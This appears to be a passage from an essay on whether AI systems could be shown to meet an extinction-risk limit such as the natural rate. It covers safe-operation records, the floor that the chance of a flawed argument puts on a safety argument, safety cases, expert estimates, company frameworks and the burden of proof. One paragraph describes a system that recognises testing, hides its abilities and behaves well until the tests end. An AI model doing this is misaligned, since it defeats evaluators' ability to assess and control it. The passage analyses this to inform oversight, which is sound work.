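| Bostrom, simplest model, people now alive | 97% | One gamble | 8 billion |
| Jones, *γ* = 2, growth and doubled lifespans | 29% | One gamble | 2.4 billion |
| Jones, *γ* = 2, growth only | 4.9% | One gamble | 400 million |
| Growiec and Prettner, *γ* = 1.5 | 0.28% | One gamble | 23 million |
| Jones's formula, discounting only for a natural rate of 1 in a million | 1 in 140,000 | One gamble | 59,000 |
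| Online view | 1 in 10,000 | Each new model | 820,000 |
| Growiec and Prettner, growing danger, *γ* = 1.5 | 1 in 11,000 | Each year | 720,000 |
| Natural rate, single estimate | 1 in a million | Each year | 8,200 |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million | Each year | 82 |
| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion | Each year | 8 |
| Kent, people now alive | 1 in 10^15 | Each year | 0.000008 |
| Tonn | 1 in 10^20 | Each year (assumed) | Under 1 in 10 billion |
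| Kent, with future generations | 1 in 10^22 | Each year | Under 1 in a trillion |

The natural-rate limits fall in the middle of the table, but that isn't evidence that they are right. A limit depends mostly on whether future people count, whether AI would lengthen lives, and how much extra income people would need to accept a small added risk of death. Someone who ignores future generations and expects AI to cure ageing has good reason to find 1 in a million far too strict, while someone who gives future generations full weight and thinks humanity could one day outlast its natural hazards has equally good reason to find it thousands of times too loose.

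Others take a position between these two. They value future generations, expect natural causes to end humanity eventually, and think AI would mainly bring wealth sooner. For them, a one-time extinction risk equal to a few years of natural risk is about right. A developer who wants to take a much larger risk has to show either that the system would save lives nothing else could save, or that waiting would not make it safer.

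## Whether any AI system could be shown to meet the limit

A developer would have to show that its system met whatever limit a regulator chose. Engineers can show that a failure is very rare from a long record without one, or from what they know about how the system works.

### Why a clean record proves almost nothing

The formula that Baum applied to humanity's survival, *P* = 1/(3*n*), also gives the number of disaster-free years, *n*, that a developer would need to show an annual risk of *P*. A limit of 1 in a million per year would take about 333,000 years, longer than modern humans have existed. Russell's 1 in 100 million would take 33 million years, and even 1 in 10,000 would take more than 3,000.

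People have used chatbots such as ChatGPT on a large scale for about four years. With *n* = 4, the formula gives 1 in 12, or about 8 percent per year. That figure is not an estimate of the danger, because the formula would give the same result for a kind of umbrella that went on sale four years ago. At 95 percent confidence, four safe years rule out only yearly risks above about 53 percent. If the true risk had been 1 percent per year, humanity would still have had a 96 percent chance of surviving the four years.

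Aviation has a much more useful record because thousands of aircraft fly at once. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so if engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a billion per flight-hour and the true chance was a hundred times higher, crashes would soon reveal the error. Running many AI systems at once would still leave a wait of 333,000 years. A thousand systems would gain 1,000 system-years of experience every year, but each would be allowed only a thousandth of the total risk, so showing that they met the limit would take a thousand times as many system-years.

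Years of safe operation with a weaker system are also poor evidence about a stronger one, because the danger that worries people comes from abilities that no system has yet had.

Smaller accidents are more common, and Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to collect data on them and on near misses. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) also recommends checking a risk estimate against the smaller disasters it predicts. This works well for asteroids, because small impacts and large ones have the same cause. It is harder to infer the risk of an AI system killing everyone from incidents such as one deleting a company's files. If there were ten serious AI incidents a year, the 1 in a million limit would require fewer than 1 in 10 million of them to end in extinction. Counting ordinary incidents can't establish a ratio that small.

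### Why an argument has a floor

A developer would therefore have to rely mainly on argument, as physicists did when they defended their colliders. Ord and colleagues used that case to show that a single argument can bring a risk down only so far. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the chance on the assumption that the report's reasoning is sound. Readers want the chance of the catastrophe itself. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

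*P*(X) = *P*(X | A) × *P*(A) + *P*(X | not A) × *P*(not A)

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the probability that it is. The second is the risk if the argument has a serious flaw, multiplied by the probability of such a flaw.

Suppose a developer argues that its system has no chance of causing extinction. Reviewers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 percent risk of extinction per year. The total risk is then 1 in 100,000 per year, which is ten times a limit of 1 in a million and a thousand times Russell's limit. The developer can't lower this figure by reaching a more reassuring conclusion, because the figure comes entirely from the chance that the argument is flawed.

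A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate by Cokol and colleagues that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Other researchers found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results they sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Research on extinction also contains errors, such as the numerical slips by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues and by Growiec and Prettner.

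Slips in arithmetic are the easiest errors to find. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations, and the argument is sound only if all three hold up:

*P*(A) = *P*(theory adequate) × *P*(model adequate, given the theory) × *P*(calculations correct)

Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was flawed because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth's interior. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. Kelvin and the bomb designers were capable people working in the hard sciences, and the designers knew what was at stake.

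For an AI system, the theory would have to predict how training will make the system behave in situations it has never encountered, and no mature theory of this kind exists. If reviewers gave the theory a 90 percent chance of being adequate, the model 90 percent and the calculations 99 percent, the whole argument would have about an 80 percent chance of being sound. The table shows the lowest total risk that different arguments could establish.

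| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total if the risk is then 1% per year | Total if the risk is then 0.1% per year | Total if the risk is then 1 in 100,000 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |

The weakest number in this calculation is the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues call it the hardest part to estimate, and admit that for a collider we have very little idea what it should be. A flawed argument can still reach the right conclusion. Brookhaven had run its collider for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety analysis ignored the observation selection effect. After they corrected for it, the risk came out at less than 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original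 bound. If Thomas is right about selection effects, the original analysis may not have needed the correction, and the correction was the mistake. Either way, experts were wrong about a safety argument, but the planet was apparently never in danger.

For AI, the number depends on how dangerous someone thinks a powerful system is without a sound reason to believe it is safe. Hubinger's forecast works out at about 1 percent per year. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10 million thinks AI meets a limit of 1 in a million without any safety argument, so the floor is no obstacle. The floor matters to people who think AI needs a safety argument to meet the limit. For them, the chance that the argument is flawed must be no greater than the limit divided by the risk if it is flawed.

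This also means that some AI systems meet the limit easily. Critics objected that the reasoning of Ord and colleagues would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that a dropped pencil has no plausible way of doing so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end in disaster. The same reply applies to a program that sorts holiday photographs, but not to a system that could design viruses or run power grids, because people can describe how such a system might cause a catastrophe.

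Ord and colleagues also accept that their argument might be wrong. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that readers should believe a report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10 percent chance that they should raise it to one in a million, as in the paper's main example. The overall estimate is then about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

### What a second argument adds

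A second, independent argument can lower the floor, because a catastrophe would then require both to be flawed. If the risk is 1 percent per year when all the arguments are flawed, two independent arguments that each have a 1 in 100 chance of a serious flaw bring the floor down to 1 in a million per year. A third brings it down to Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million. To meet the limit of 1 in a million, a single argument could have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, and hardly any human reasoning is that reliable.

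Physicists have used this method. When critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered in three steps, each covering the case in which the one before it fails. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that got stuck inside the Earth, with no ill effect. If it lasted and also lost its charge, it would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will otherwise last, or grow so fast that black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

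The method does not justify every small number. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster, but Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^−40 in a talk at Oxford. If each of the three steps had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, all three would fail together once in a billion cases. That is far more often than 10^−40, which can only be the risk assuming the physics is right.

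Arguments are independent only if a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the others more likely. If several arguments share an assumption that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, the floor goes back to 1 in 100,000 however many arguments there are. People can make the same mistakes too, especially when they all want the same answer. Ord and colleagues recommend having other researchers repeat the calculations, checking whether separate theories predict the same risk, and having one team try to demonstrate a danger while another assesses it.

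AI developers who follow the practice of older industries would write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of argument a safety case can contain. The developer can argue that the system lacks dangerous abilities, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

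One cause could defeat all three layers, so they are not independent. A system that recognised when people were testing it could hide its abilities and behave well until the tests ended. The evidence for the first and third arguments would then be worthless, and engineers would have designed the safeguards for a weaker system than the one they had. If the risk of extinction is 1 percent when all the layers fail, a developer would have to show that the chance of such deception was below 1 in 10,000 to meet a limit of 1 in a million. No test can yet show that, because the system might be deceiving that test too. The argument from lack of ability is the strongest for today's systems, but it will stop holding as developers build more capable ones.

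Independent assessors are also scarce. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often choose and pay their outside assessors and set the scope of the work, and may be able to stop publication of unfavourable results. Only a handful of organisations have the expertise and computing power for rigorous assessments, and outsiders who can see only a system's outputs tend to miss risks. Under these conditions, even an honest assessor may repeat the developer's mistakes.

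### What expert estimates are worth

A regulator could skip the argument about a particular system and ask experts for a probability. Russell testified that he had no good number himself, called Acemoglu's 25 percent a "best guess", and couldn't say where the other widely quoted estimates came from.

An article on ScienceAlert about Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* distinguishes calibration from discrimination. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often things happen, so events given a 10 percent chance happen about a tenth of the time. They discriminate well if they rank the risks in the right order. Nobody can check the calibration of estimates of human extinction, because there are no observations to compare them with. Ord's ranking of AI above asteroids might be right even if every value in his list were wrong, but checking whether an AI system meets a limit requires accurate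 values.

Some very small probabilities can be estimated reliably. A lottery operator can confidently say that a ticket has a 1 in 10 million chance of winning because the operator designed the draw and knows how it works. An expert who puts AI's extinction risk at 1 in 10 million per year has no such knowledge, and nobody could check the estimate by collecting millions of similar forecasts.

The difficulty grows when experts disagree. Suppose nine experts put the yearly extinction risk from a system at one in a billion, and a tenth puts it at 1 percent. The ordinary average is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times a limit of 1 in a million. Forecasters often prefer the geometric mean, which averages the powers of ten and gives about 1 in 200 million, well below the limit. Whether the system met the limit would therefore depend on which average the regulator chose. With the ordinary average,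 any one of the ten experts could block the system by putting the risk above 1 in 100,000.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that a risk already estimated to be high can't be a hundred times higher than the estimate, but it could be many times lower. A forecast of 10 percent is therefore more likely to be a large overestimate than a large underestimate. Even a forecast that is far too high can still give a reason to think that a system exceeds the limit. A low forecast isn't enough to show that a system meets it.

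*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of such rough numbers. Its main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Risk managers commonly work with imprecise, disputed probabilities based on expert judgement, and they have nothing better to use when a choice can't be avoided. This is a fair defence of acting on a warning, but it doesn't help a developer who needs to prove that the risk is below one in a million.

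Companies also have a reason to want low estimates. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company can exploit the subjectivity of the process to get the number it wants and make it look plausible. They suggest bringing in a more varied group of outside assessors and asking each about only one step toward a disaster. For a biological attack, the steps could be having the idea, acquiring the agent, growing more of it, preparing it and releasing it. If each of these five steps has about a 1 in 16 chance given the ones before, the total is about 1 in a million. This way, no assessor knows which answer would bring the total under the limit. But errors multiply, so if every estimate is too low by a factor of three, the total is too low by a factor of 243.

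### What companies actually promise

A few AI companies have begun to use safety cases, though only for particular risks. Ziosi and colleagues name Anthropic and Google DeepMind as examples. In their published safety frameworks, AI companies are vague about how much risk they accept. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest (34 percent) and Cohere lowest (8 percent). Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. None stated its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity or described how it had set that tolerance.

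Some companies do define the harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, but it did not state what probability of such harm would be acceptable. For misuse, xAI set a threshold of more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it did not set a tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind wrote of its thresholds for misaligned AI that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". Loss of control is the route to extinction that concerns Russell most, and the companies' plans for preventing it were the weakest part of their safeguards, with a median score of 6 percent.

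These scores depend partly on the scorers' choices. One author, Siméon Campos, had also led the work on the risk management scheme that supplied the criteria. The study measured what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. Its authors also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But it is easy to check whether a document contains a probability, and none of the twelve stated one as a limit on catastrophic harm.

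A company may also have a legal reason to be vague. Under California's SB-53, it can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A company that promised to keep extinction risk below 1 in a million couldn't show prosecutors that it had kept its promise.

The review by Ziosi and colleagues, published in April 2026, found that companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of probabilities. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards. It shows that harm is possible but not how likely it is, because that also depends on who has access to the system and how well society can defend itself. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows qualitative ratings such as "moderate" or "critical", so a company can comply without calculating a probability. Developers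 also often leave out the safety margin that the code requires for testing errors and safeguard failures.

Many developers measure risk against a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If each new model is only slightly riskier than the last, every release can pass while total risk keeps rising. A fixed limit such as the natural rate would prevent this if anyone could measure the total.

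Some researchers want safety cases to show that the probability of a catastrophe stays below a set level for as long as a system is in use, as the natural-rate limit would require. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that the method suits a technology changing as fast as AI. Engineers developed safety cases for mature systems whose hazards they understood. A well-organised safety case for an AI system could create false confidence because it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

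### Letting the limit work indirectly

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed a way around the measurement problem. They argued that companies should use a risk threshold mainly to set capability thresholds, and base their decisions on those. A company would first set the tolerable risk, then work out how a system might cause harm, and finally identify the capabilities that would push the risk above that level.

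Under a limit of 1 in a million per year, a company might estimate that a model able to guide amateurs through making a pandemic virus would lead to one deliberate release every hundred years, and that 1 in 1,000 of these releases would kill everyone. The risk would be 1 in 100,000 per year, so the company couldn't deploy a model with this ability unless safeguards cut the risk at least tenfold. Testers can check for the ability far more easily than they can check the probability of extinction.

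The uncertainty remains, but it now lies in the choice of threshold. If 1 in 100,000 releases would kill everyone, rather than 1 in 1,000, the risk is 1 in 10 million and the company may release the model with no safeguards. No experiment could determine which figure is right. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without settling them, at least until estimates improve. A company that crossed one might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests. That is sensible for most harms, but it gives up much of what Russell wants, since a company could cross the limit and still go ahead.

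### Whether the burden of proof rescues the limit

Russell's supporters can reply that the difficulty of verification counts against the developer. People who want to expose everyone to a risk should have to prove that it is small enough, and should not build the system if they can't. On this view, the limit is useful even if nobody ever measures an AI system's risk.

The reply is persuasive because the evidence is so weak. A regulator that had to prove a system's risk was above 1 in a million would nearly always fail, and so would a developer that had to prove it was below. Who bears the burden of proof therefore matters more than the number chosen as the limit.

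One objection is that the burden of proof belongs to the people who predict disaster. The Reflective Altruism blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises what it calls the nontrivial probability gambit, in which someone gives an implausible claim a probability such as 1 percent without substantial new evidence and then relies on the enormous stakes. The post calls for extensive argument to support such figures. The 1 percent used here for a system whose safety argument has failed is open to this criticism, since it matches one researcher's forecast and no measurement supports it. But in medicine, the burden falls on whoever creates the risk. A drug company must show that its product is safe enough before selling it, even if no critic has shown that it does harm.

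The comparison with medicine also shows a weakness in the reply. Regulators ask drug companies for evidence that the companies can obtain. A trial of 3,000 patients with no serious reactions can exclude, at 95 percent confidence, only a risk above 1 in 1,000. Regulators approve the drug and watch for rarer reactions later. If they required proof before the first sale that the risk was below 1 in a million, they would approve nothing. Nobody could respond after an extinction, so requiring proof in advance is easier to defend for AI. But for any system with a plausible way of causing extinction, the requirement amounts to a ban.

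If so, the natural rate has little effect on the result. With a 1 in 5 chance that the argument is flawed and a 1 percent annual risk if it is, the total risk is 1 in 500 per year, which exceeds limits of 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million. A regulator would reach the same decision under any of these limits, so the research on craters and fossils would not affect it. Supporters of a ban would do better to argue for one openly. The choice of limit starts to matter only when developers have several independent arguments and can bring the floor down into the range of the candidate limits.

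*Big Bang, Low Bar* considers the worry that counting tiny probabilities of enormous disasters could forbid almost anything, and answers that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answer works while forecasters give estimates like 10 percent. But if developers ever reduced the risk to about 1 in 10 million per year, the probability would be tiny, and a limit of 1 in 100 million would still block them. The regulator would then be forbidding a technology for exceeding the limit, even though nobody could tell the two levels of risk apart.

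A regulator could set a burden of proof that developers are able to meet. It could require at least two arguments that rest on different evidence, a team paid to find faults in them, assessors whom the developer neither chooses nor pays, and a published estimate of the chance that the whole case is wrong. Inspectors could check each requirement, but a developer could meet them all and still be running a system with an extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 per year.
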